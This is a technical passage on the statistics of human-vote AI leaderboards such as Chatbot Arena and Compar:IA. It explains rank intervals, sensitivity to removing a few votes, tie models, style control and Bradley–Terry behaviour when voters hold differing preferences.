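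Turning such intervals into ranks is harder because each rank depends on all the scores. Chiang and colleagues constructed intervals that would, with a chosen probability, all contain their models' true scores at once. With that same probability, no model would be placed below its true rank. The printout instead has a separate 95 percent interval for each model. About one in twenty of these should miss the true score, or about 21 on a leaderboard of 427 models.

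Arena's rank spread is also cautious because its best possible rank assumes that a model's true score is at the top of its interval and every rival's is at the bottom, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The spread may therefore contain the true rank quite reliably in practice, but it isn't a 95 percent interval for the rank.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to uncertainty by looking for the smallest number of votes they would have to remove to put a different model in first place. Their main dataset contains 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena. There are about 1.7 billion possible pairs of votes alone, so the researchers could not test every set. Instead, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed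 the votes with the largest effects and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed.

Removing just two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses matter most because of the condition on predicted wins. Removing a loss leaves a model's actual wins unchanged but lowers its predicted wins by the chance it had of winning that vote. Relative to its prediction, the model therefore gains half a win if the opponent was equal, and 0.95 of a win if it had a 95 percent chance of winning.

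An AI judge considered both votes atypical, but atypical votes aren't necessarily mistakes. A strong model should occasionally lose to weak ones if it faces them often enough, and deleting only the runner-up's surprising losses would give it an unfair advantage over its rivals.

The result mainly shows that the two models were almost exactly tied. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1 percent of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 runs, and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. Removing 1 percent at random typically changes the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that disappears in 23 percent of runs must be only about 0.07 standard errors. The confidence intervals would already have shown that such a lead was not clear. In the other eight datasets, which included basketball and tennis results, the leader stayed first in every run.

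*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing votes, adding new ones and removing whole models. The table compares the number of changes each study needed to replace the top-ranked model. Vision Arena compares models that answer questions about images, WebDev Arena compares models that build web pages, and MT-Bench has a fixed set of 80 questions.

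| Dataset | Votes | Removed by Huang and colleagues | Removed by Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed by Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

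Reversing a vote between the top two takes a win from one and gives it to the other, which has twice the effect of removing the vote. This would explain why half as many reversals as removals are enough on MT-Bench and Vision Arena. On WebDev Arena, one search needed 18 removals and the other 179, which is a reason for caution about the method. Both studies checked that their changes worked, but neither proved that a smaller set would fail. Each number is therefore an upper limit on the minimum, and a leaderboard may still be fragile even if the search finds no small set of votes that changes it.

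Taking the intervals into account makes rankings more robust, but a small number of votes can still change them. When Huang and colleagues counted models with overlapping intervals as tied, removing 29 of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to bring another model into the tie for first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to finish with its whole interval above the other's. Meeting this test took, on average, 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their scores. For the 22nd and 23rd models on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of 2.

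Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged responses to carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench with AI judges was also fairly robust, requiring 40 removals from 2,400 votes. Huang and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores, and a near tie at the top is less likely among the six models on MT-Bench than among the 64 on Chatbot Arena.

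Thirty carefully chosen reversals barely changed the overall order of the Chatbot Arena list. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured a Kendall's τ of about 0.985 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical order. With 64 models, this corresponds to about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changing places. Deleting the most influential model and its votes, 6.2 percent of the total, had a larger effect, moving 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. Arena avoids this effect when it retires a model from the leaderboard because it keeps the model's past votes in the calculation.

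Only Arena can delete votes from its database, and its cleaning rules remove far more than a handful. In July 2025, its filter for repeated prompts discarded around 10 percent of submitted votes, and a filter for attempts to reveal the models' identities caught less than 4 percent. These rules are sensible, but slightly different ones could easily swap the ranks of two nearly tied models. Outsiders can add votes, and in the 57,477-vote dataset, nine well-chosen additions changed the leader.

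Both studies used old datasets that are much smaller than the nine million votes on the November 2026 text leaderboard. The number of votes that must be removed to overturn a given point lead between two models grows in proportion to the votes they have received. But new models keep arriving near the top with few votes, so near ties for first place will keep appearing.

### Sampling error and model error

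Standard errors and vote removal both address how much the scores depend on which votes were collected. The standard errors are reliable only if the votes are nearly independent, but Huang and colleagues note that one person may judge several prompts. If that person always prefers long answers, ten of their votes contain less information than ten votes from different people, and a confidence interval that treats the votes as independent will be too narrow.

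Model error, by contrast, remains however many people vote. Bradley–Terry describes the 90,951 pairs on Arena's text leaderboard with only 426 free scores, and Fang and colleagues attribute both its simplicity and its limited flexibility to this small number of scores.

Among three models from the earlier population with two opposing camps, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 percent of the time. The best-fitting scores put A 47 points ahead of B and predict that A beats B 57 percent of the time and C 63 percent of the time. Both predictions are off by about three percentage points, but the predicted total of A's wins is exactly right.

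With 100 votes per pair, the margin of error on the lead over B is about 56 points, and there are too few votes to reliably distinguish this population from one that follows Bradley–Terry. With 10,000 votes per pair, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, so the interval runs from 41 to 53. Matching A's actual 60 percent win rate against B would take a lead of 70 points, far outside the interval. With this many votes, comparing the predicted and observed win rates for each pair would clearly reveal the problem, which the interval doesn't show.

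## Ties and presentation effects

The Bradley–Terry formula assigns no probability to a tie, yet Arena's voters often decline to pick a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a public log of 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7 percent of them, and in another 17.0 percent the voter said both responses were bad. The fitted scores depend on how the analyst treats these votes.

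### Dropping, splitting and modelling ties

Suppose that 100 people compare models A and B. A gets 45 votes, B gets 25, and 30 people declare a tie.

Dropping the ties leaves 45 votes against 25. A's log-odds are ln(45/25) = 0.59, a lead of 102 rating points.

Counting each tie as half a win for both models gives A 60 wins and B 40. The log-odds fall to ln(60/40) = 0.41, or 70 points. According to Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena used an equivalent rule that counted each win or loss twice and each tie as one win plus one loss. Doubling every count leaves the scores unchanged.

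One can also give ties a probability of their own. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that people declare a tie when the two options seem too close to tell apart. Let η be the smallest difference in appeal that a voter notices, and a and b the two utilities:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a − η)))

The remaining 30 percent is the probability of a tie. To match the 45 percent for A, a − b − η must be ln(45/55), or −0.20. To match the 25 percent for B, b − a − η must be ln(25/75), or −1.10. Solving the two equations gives A a lead, a − b, of 0.45 and a threshold η of 0.65.

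Roger Davidson's model of 1970 treats the tie as a third option, whose strength depends on the strengths p = exp(a) and q = exp(b) of the two competitors:

P(A wins) = p / (p + q + ν√(pq))

P(tie) = ν√(pq) / (p + q + ν√(pq))

The odds of a win for A against a win for B are still p/q, so A's lead is 0.59, the same as after dropping the ties. The tie parameter ν is the number of ties divided by the square root of wins times losses, which is 30 / √(45 × 25) = 0.89. With this value, two equally good models would tie 31 percent of the time.

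The treatments make different assumptions about the 30 undecided people, which become clear if one imagines the site without a tie button.

| Treatment | A's lead in utility | Lead in rating points | A's votes out of 100 without a tie button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping ties | 0.59 | 102 | 64 |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | 70 | 60 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.45 | 78 | 61 |
| Davidson | 0.59 | 102 | 64 |

Counting a tie as half a win assumes that undecided voters would split evenly if they had to choose. The Rao–Kupper model implies that they would act on differences too small to notice, so 16 of the 30 would choose A. Davidson's model and dropping ties both imply that they would divide in the same proportions as the other voters, so 19 would choose A. An arena could test which assumption is closest to the truth by hiding the tie button in a random sample of contests.

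The treatment of ties matters more when some models tie more often than others. Suppose A also meets a model C and gets 63 votes to C's 35, with 2 ties. Excluding ties, A beats both B and C at odds of 1.8 to 1, so dropping the ties gives B and C equal ratings. Counting each tie as half a win puts B 30 points ahead of C because B ties with A more often.

### Ties on easy prompts

Whether B deserves those 30 points depends on why people declare ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that ties often reflect the prompt more than the models. For example, almost any model will correctly name the capital of France.

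One study tested four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley–Terry, on three public sets of Arena votes. Each system predicted the result of a vote from its current ratings, then updated them. Skipping the update after a tie made the predictions more accurate on average, even though the test still included ties. For Bradley–Terry the average gain was 1.1 percent, and on votes about AI search tools accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. Skipping the same number of votes at random did not help. The gain is small and may not carry over to a batch fit, in which recent ties do not pull the ratings together.

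Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37 percent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on ties, which became rarer only in the tenth of contests with the widest gaps, and then by 4 to 11 percent.

This nearly flat pattern looks more like Davidson's model than Rao and Kupper's. With the parameters from the worked example, widening the gap from zero to 174 points lowers the tie rate from 31 to 28 percent in Davidson's model and from 31 to 25 percent in Rao and Kupper's. The comparison is rough because it depends on how wide the gaps in the data were.

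Both models also use one tie parameter for every pair, although related AI systems tend to tie more often. Ameli and colleagues (2025) gave each pair its own threshold, built from a few numbers per system. They reported that existing tie models left prediction errors of 10 to 20 percent on Arena's data. Their full framework also allows the noise in different systems' performances to be correlated. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of Arena votes between similar systems, describes its results on held-out votes as mixed across metrics, so it is not clear that the extra flexibility improves predictions.

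Ties on easy prompts can still help someone choose a model. If two models do equally well on most of what people ask, the choice between them matters less, and counting each tie as half a win for each model reflects this by bringing their scores closer together. Scores computed without ties show only which model tends to win when people see a difference.

### "Both are bad" votes and the outside option

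All of these formulas treat a tie between two excellent responses the same as a tie between two useless ones. Huang and colleagues describe Arena's fit in terms of wins, losses and ties, so a "both are bad" vote can be counted only as a tie, if it is counted at all.

Economists deal with refusals by adding an *outside option*, such as a commuter's decision to stay at home instead of taking the car, bus or train. For votes, the outside option is to reject both responses. Its utility can serve as the missing zero of the scale, which gives it a strength of exp(0) = 1:

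P(A wins) = p / (1 + p + q)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + p + q)

Suppose the 30 undecided people in the worked example had all said "both are bad". Then p = 45/30 = 1.5 and q = 25/30 = 0.83, so A's utility is 0.41 and B's is −0.18. If both utilities rose by 1, rejections would fall from 30 to 14 percent. Ordinary votes could not show this improvement, because A would still beat B at odds of 1.8 to 1.

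The calculation works only if the outside option keeps the same value. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) notes that a logit with a fixed outside option predicts more refusals when the available options have low ratings. It proposes other models in which the value of refusing depends on which options are available. On Arena, the value of refusing seems to have changed over time.

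Chen and colleagues assumed that a voter rejects both responses when neither reaches the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer. With Gumbel noise, raising the threshold would increase rejections without changing the odds of choosing A over B, because which response the voter prefers is independent of how appealing the preferred response is.

A similar pattern appeared in 1,260,967 votes between fixed versions of models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. In the outside-option formula, this rise is equivalent to both models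 losing 88 rating points in about five months, although neither had changed.

Harder prompts could have the same effect, but adjusting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversation reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Individual voters also became harsher over time, although the log tracks them imperfectly, by internet address. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Prompts may have changed in ways the log does not capture, but higher standards more plausibly explain most of the rise.

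"Both are bad" votes therefore measure quality against a standard that rises as people get used to better AI. A leaderboard could correct for this by keeping some old models in the pool. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' contests and subtracted it, the average rise for an unchanged model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

No leaderboard appears to use these votes as an outside option. LMArena's ranking package implements the Bradley–Terry model and an extension that accepts extra inputs. The French government's arena, Compar:IA, also ranks models with Bradley–Terry, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

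### Adding style to the regression

Arena uses the extra inputs for *style control*, an adjustment for how responses look. Arena gives the ease of adding such inputs as one of its reasons for choosing Bradley–Terry. Each row of the regression table gets further columns for the differences in length and formatting between the two responses:

log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

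Each difference is A's value minus B's, measured in standard deviations, and the fit estimates the coefficients γ together with the scores. It can separate the effects of style from the scores because a model's style varies between responses. If A does better against B when A's response has more bold text than usual, the coefficient for bold will tend to be positive.

The scores a and b then describe how the models would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting. Suppose A leads B by 87 points, A's responses typically have one standard deviation more bold text than B's, and such a difference raises the odds of winning by 19 percent. The natural logarithm of 1.19 is 0.174, or 30 points, so A's adjusted lead is about 57 points.

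### Length and formatting on Compar:IA

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. Visitors compare two anonymous responses, as on Arena. The study dropped ties and used 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. Because people can vote partway through a conversation, the researchers reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting.

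The fitted models include each formatting feature alone, then all five together, and then all five with length and several measures of language. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when a response exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
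| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates for formatting mostly shrink from left to right because long responses also tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. The estimate for a feature on its own includes the effects of others that usually accompany it, so these numbers do not measure the effect of adding only bold text. The researchers measured vocabulary as the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to response length. The effect of vocabulary was robust in their checks, but it may partly reflect specialist terms in more informative answers.

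Adjusting for formatting alone left the overall order largely intact, with a correlation of 0.985 between the raw and adjusted scores. However, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th of 116 models and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment, which used the 127,092 votes that had every measurement, moved 36 models by at least ten places.

Compar:IA applies its own style control by default, though visitors can turn it off. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first on the live leaderboard with the default setting and 47th in the raw ranking. Mistral Medium ranked 28th with the default setting and second in the raw ranking.

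### Bias or part of the answer

The case for style control is that people may reward the look of a response before judging its content. A developer could then climb the ranking by training a model to write longer responses with more bold text, without making it more accurate or useful. Some of the French evidence fits this worry. In the full fit, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8 percent when people voted after one exchange but by only 3.1 percent after several, when they had more to judge by. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

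A long answer may be long because it is complete, in which case removing the effect of length would penalise a model for being thorough. Headers may also help readers find the part they need. Extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 percent among shorter responses but by only 6.3 percent among longer ones, which suggests a preference for complete answers more than for length itself. Bold text helped most when people wanted advice or a summary, and showed no clear benefit in translations, where emphasis has little use. These task comparisons are tentative because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword and did not validate the categories.

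Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, in which visual cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they learned. Choosing between chatbot responses is a different task, but the finding suggests that not all formatting is decoration.

If users value presentation, style control changes what the ranking measures. Raw scores describe which responses people prefer as the models write them, while adjusted scores describe which they would prefer if every model wrote with the same length and formatting. People who use the models will not receive those standardized responses, but the adjusted ranking could still suit a company that plans to reformat every response before its customers read it.

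Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use human votes, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, but each difference was within the margin of error. For the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 across 38 models. Those models did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which had moved so far on the live site. Even a clear difference would not have settled which ranking to prefer, because people may reasonably want qualities that benchmarks do not measure.

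The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary the formatting of otherwise identical responses. Both are good ideas. The experiments would show whether formatting itself wins votes, but not whether it should count toward a ranking, since people might prefer the formatted version for being easier to use. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly and accurately readers find information in each version.

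## What a single score measures when voters differ

Style control assigns every voter the same taste for length and bold text, and Bradley–Terry assigns every voter the same utilities for the AI systems. The mixed logit lets these utilities vary from voter to voter and treats each vote as coming from a randomly chosen voter.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a version with a fixed number of user types, as a basis for personal recommendations. Users of the same type share the same utilities, although noise can still make their votes differ. If w₁ is the share of users who belong to type 1, a₁ and b₁ are their utilities for models A and B, and σ is the logistic function, then

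win rate of A over B = w₁σ(a₁ − b₁) + w₂σ(a₂ − b₂) + …

A type can also be a user paired with a prompt, because the same person may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define types this way when they apply the model to Chatbot Arena in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

The population win rate is therefore an average of logistic probabilities. It generally differs from the logistic function of the average utility gap, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Increasing a user's gap from 0 to 1 raises A's chance of getting the vote from 50 to 73 percent, but increasing it from 4 to 5 raises the chance only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. A gap of 5 represents a preference five times as strong as a gap of 1, but it moves A's chance only about twice as far from 50 percent.

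### A winner with lower average utility

This flattening can reverse the order of two models. Suppose β is 1, A is better by 5 for 20 percent of users, and B is better by 1 for everyone else.

| Users | A's utility minus B's | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5 | 99.3% |
| 80% | −1 | 26.9% |
| Everyone | +0.2 on average | 41.4% |

B wins about 59 percent of the votes, although A has the higher average utility and the logistic function of the average utility gap would give A 55 percent. With only two models, a Bradley–Terry fit can match the win rate exactly, so B's score is higher by ln(58.6/41.4), or about 0.35, which is equivalent to 60 rating points.

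Strengthening the minority's preference would hardly increase A's share of the votes, because the minority already votes for A almost every time. If A were better by 50 for the 20 percent, its lead in average utility would grow from 0.2 to 9.2, but B would still win 58 percent of the votes.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of such a population. A company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college and asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and find it slightly annoying, while poorer students may need it to work out how to pay for college. The votes favor leaving the information out, even though including it has higher average utility.

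The strong preferences should not necessarily prevail. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A win rate limits any one person's effect on the result. Average utility also requires a common unit for different people's utilities, and the gaps of 5 and 1 are comparable only if both groups vote with equal care or other evidence puts the gaps on the same scale.

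The amount of noise also affects which model wins. If the utilities stay the same but β falls to 0.1, votes become noisier and every gap lies on the nearly straight middle part of the logistic curve. A then wins 50.5 percent of the votes, so the ranking matches the order of average utility. As β rises, each person votes more consistently. B overtakes A when β reaches about 0.37, which reverses that order, and A's win rate keeps falling towards 20 percent, the share of users who prefer it.

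More votes would not correct the order, because B would also get 59 percent if everyone preferred it by 0.35. In a related result, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when voters always choose the option they prefer, no method that receives only anonymous votes can always find the order of average utilities, even with unlimited votes on every pair. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, look for the missing information in repeated votes by the same user on the same task.

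### When average utility and votes agree

The fitted scores can order the models by average utility even when users disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens, except with some unusual distributions, if users' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Suppose A has a higher average utility than B. A's utilities then have the same distribution as B's, shifted upward, so A does at least as well as B against every other option and wins more than half of its direct contests with B.

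For two models, a symmetric distribution of utility gaps around their average is enough. In the 20–80 population the gaps are heavily skewed, because a few users have a large gap in one direction and many have a small gap in the other. AI models could easily produce this pattern. For example, a model that was the only good one in Hungarian but slightly worse than its rivals in every other language would have a few very satisfied users and many slightly dissatisfied ones.

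Even when the scores rank two models correctly, disagreement among users can shrink the gap between them. If half of users prefer A by 3 and the other half prefer B by 2, A leads by 0.5 on average and wins 53.6 percent of the votes. The fitted lead is 25 rating points, compared with 87 if every user preferred A by 0.5. A small gap between scores can therefore mean that two models are similar or that users strongly disagree about them.

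### Scores and average win rates

With more than two models, we can use the condition that predicted wins equal observed wins to find what the fit ranks models by. Suppose a site draws both members of each pair independently from the same pool and draws again if it gets the same model twice. Let fⱼ be model j's share of the pool and sⱼ its score. If there are enough votes to make sampling error negligible, the result follows in four steps.

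1. The site compares models i and j with a frequency proportional to fᵢfⱼ. For model i, the matching condition is that the sum of fᵢfⱼσ(sᵢ − sⱼ) over all opponents j equals the sum of fᵢfⱼP(i beats j).
2. Dividing both sides by fᵢ leaves an average over opponents, weighted by how common each one is.
3. An imaginary contest between model i and itself would add fᵢ/2 to both sides. The right side is then model i's average win rate against the whole pool. The left side is G(sᵢ), where G(x) is the sum of fⱼσ(x − sⱼ) over all models in the pool.
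4. G is the same function for every model, and it always increases with x. A model with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for pools where all options are equally common, and found that it also holds if the fit includes a penalty on the squares of the scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended it to pools with unequal frequencies. They were studying direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

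The derivation puts no restrictions on the win rates, so the scores rank systems by average win rate, or Borda score, even when there are many types of voters and the votes violate Bradley–Terry badly. The gaps between scores, however, depend on the shape of G.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if users always vote for the model they prefer, a model's average win rate is its percentile in each user's ranking (the percentage of the pool that the user considers worse), averaged over users. If a user's utilities for the models follow a bell curve, exceptional quality raises this average only slightly more than high quality does. Moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it takes a model from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but moving from two standard deviations above the mean to three takes it only from about the 98th to the 99.9th.

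In an experiment with simulated votes, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every user's utility for an option equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, an option was worth twice its number to half of the users and nothing to the other half, so its average utility still equalled its number. The fitted scores closely followed average win rates rather than average utilities. The option at 1.0 had the highest average utility, but its average win rate works out at 55 percent, against 89 percent for the option at 0.79.

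Such reversals can happen even when the majority votes for the option with the higher average utility on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also constructed a case with three options, in which users vote consistently. Option A has utility 10 for 60 percent of users and 0 for the rest. B has utility 3 for 90 percent of users, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the others. C has utility 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A wins 60 percent of its votes against both B and C, while B wins 90 percent against C. B therefore averages 65 percent across its two pairs, compared with 60 percent for A. When all pairs are equally common, the fit puts B about 25 rating points ahead of A. If C made up less than a quarter of the pool, and A and B were equally common, A would rank first.

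### Opponents and the ranking

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, but its average utility doesn't, so a third response, C, can determine whether A or B ranks higher by win rate. Shirali and colleagues constructed an example with two equally large groups of users and three responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Utility for first group | Utility for second group | Average utility | Win rate against C |
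|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57.5% |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 52.0% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | – |

B has the highest average utility and beats A with 50.2 percent of the votes. But A does better than B against C, so A's rank improves as C becomes more common. Shirali and colleagues report that if A and B are equally common, raising C's frequency from 2 to 4 percent moves A ahead of B. At both frequencies, their average win rates differ by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. When all three responses are equally common, A leads B by about 12 rating points.

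Collecting more votes at the same frequencies would only make the ranking more precise, but noisier votes would change the order. Shirali and colleagues found that halving β returns B to first place, even when all three responses are equally common.

The loss in average utility can be much larger if one opponent appears in most of the comparisons. In an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues, responses A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 5 for 97 percent of users, and 0, 5 and 0 for the other 3 percent. A has an average utility of 0.97, more than six times B's 0.15, and would win 71 percent of direct votes between them. But B wins 3.6 percent of its votes against C, while A wins only 3.2 percent. If nearly all votes on A and B are against C, the fitted model gives B the higher score. The example is extreme, because C has to appear more than a hundred times as often as each of the others.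 A later section covers the largest possible losses.

Shirali and colleagues also used real answers from a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated each answer's utility for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. When all four answers were sampled equally often, however, the third answer had the highest average win rate, although it was no group's first choice. Shifting a fifth of the sampling frequency from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest average win rate. The result shows that such reversals can occur but not how common they are, because Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an illustration and the utilities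 depend on an assumed model of how people answer surveys.

### Pairings without a common pool

Scores can be completely unrelated to average win rates if different models meet different opponents. Suppose a site compares A only with C, C with D, and D with B. A beats C 60 percent of the time, C and D are equally strong, and B beats D 70 percent of the time. Adding the log-odds along the chain puts B 77 points above A.

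If the site also collected votes on the other pairs, it might find that A beats B 60 percent of the time and beats D 80 percent of the time, while B and C split their votes evenly. A would have an average win rate of 67 percent, compared with 53 percent for B, and would do better than B against every opponent. So A would rank first for any common pool of opponents, but the scores from the chain put B first.

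The derivation breaks down at step 4 because the models have different sets of opponents, so there is no longer a single function G.

Gölz and colleagues are concerned that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. The reweighting described earlier addresses much of this problem. If all pairs had met, the reweighted scores would order models by their plain average win rate against the others on the list. But reweighting doesn't determine which models should be on the list. With equal weights, a win over a forgotten model from 2023 counts as much as a win over a current rival, and adding several copies of a model would have the same effect as making it a more frequent opponent.

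### When votes have a Bradley–Terry form

A mixture of user types does not generally follow a single Bradley–Terry model, even if each user does. Shirali and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with three responses, A, B and C. Adding the log-odds of A over C and C over B predicts that A beats B 55.5 percent of the time, but A actually wins 49.8 percent. No single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates because the two user types have different utilities.

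Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask when a set of comparisons has a Bradley–Terry form. Each record in their data contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. For each pair of responses, they divide the probability of a record in which A wins and B loses by the probability of one in which B wins and A loses. The preferences have a Bradley–Terry form exactly when every response can be assigned a positive strength such that this ratio equals A's strength divided by B's. This is the rule that log-odds add, applied only to pairs that appear in the data.

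A developer can guarantee this form by drawing the winner and the loser independently for each prompt, for example with winners from one pool of responses and losers from another.

| Response | Share of winners | Share of losers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

The probability of drawing A as winner and B as loser is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A therefore beats B at odds of 2.5 to 1. B beats C at the same odds. A beats C at 0.25 to 0.04, or 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 × 2.5. A response's strength is its share of winners divided by its share of losers, and its score is the logarithm of this ratio.

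Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse. If the preferences have a Bradley–Terry form, some set of independently drawn winners and losers gives the same preferences, even if the original winners and losers were not independent.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether winners and losers are independent to diagnose a poor fit. Bradley–Terry may fit badly, for example, if people wrote each winning response by editing the losing one. This check could mislead on Arena, because the site always draws two different models. Independent draws would sometimes pick the same model as both winner and loser, so Arena's winners and losers can't be independent even if the votes follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Comparing predicted and observed win rates is a more direct test.

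A good fit on the compared pairs is also weak evidence that the model predicts other pairs well. In the chain from A to C to D to B, a Bradley–Terry model can exactly match any three win rates between 0 and 100 percent, because the three gaps between scores can be set separately. Its prediction for A against B could still be badly wrong.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

If no set of scores matches the win rates, maximum likelihood chooses the closest match. Suppose that A truly beats B with probability p, and the fitted scores imply probability q. The average negative log-likelihood of a vote on this pair is

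−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is the sum of two quantities. One is the unpredictability of the votes, which depends only on p, so no choice of scores can change it. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual preferences, as measured by this weighted average.

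For small errors, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so one large error adds more to it than several small ones with the same total. The divergence also depends on the true win rate. Predicting 92 percent when the true rate is 95 produces nearly four times as much divergence as predicting 57 percent when the true rate is 60. A lopsided contest therefore influences the scores more than a close one with the same number of votes and the same size of error.

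In the example from Shirali and colleagues, when all three pairs are equally common, the fit spreads the unavoidable error evenly, and each predicted win rate is off by about 1.9 percentage points. If nearly all votes involve C, the predictions for A against C and B against C become almost exact, but the fit predicts that A beats B 55.5 percent of the time when the true rate is 49.8. Anyone who cares mostly about A against B would be better off with the even mix.

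Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of simulated preferences among 16 items. One set followed Bradley–Terry exactly. They altered the other to depart from Bradley–Terry without changing the closest Bradley–Terry model. They then trained small neural networks on up to 131,072 comparisons from each set.

| | Error in win probabilities with 128 comparisons | With 131,072 comparisons |
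|---|---|---|
| Preferences that follow Bradley–Terry | 6.9 percentage points | 2.8 percentage points |
| Altered preferences | 10.2 percentage points | 6.6 percentage points |

As the data grew, the learned scores in both cases moved towards the same target. The scores learned from the altered preferences got at least as close to it as the other scores did, but their predicted win probabilities remained much less accurate. The size of the remaining error depends on how strongly the researchers altered the preferences and does not indicate how large the error would be on real votes.

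### Predicting votes and recovering average utility

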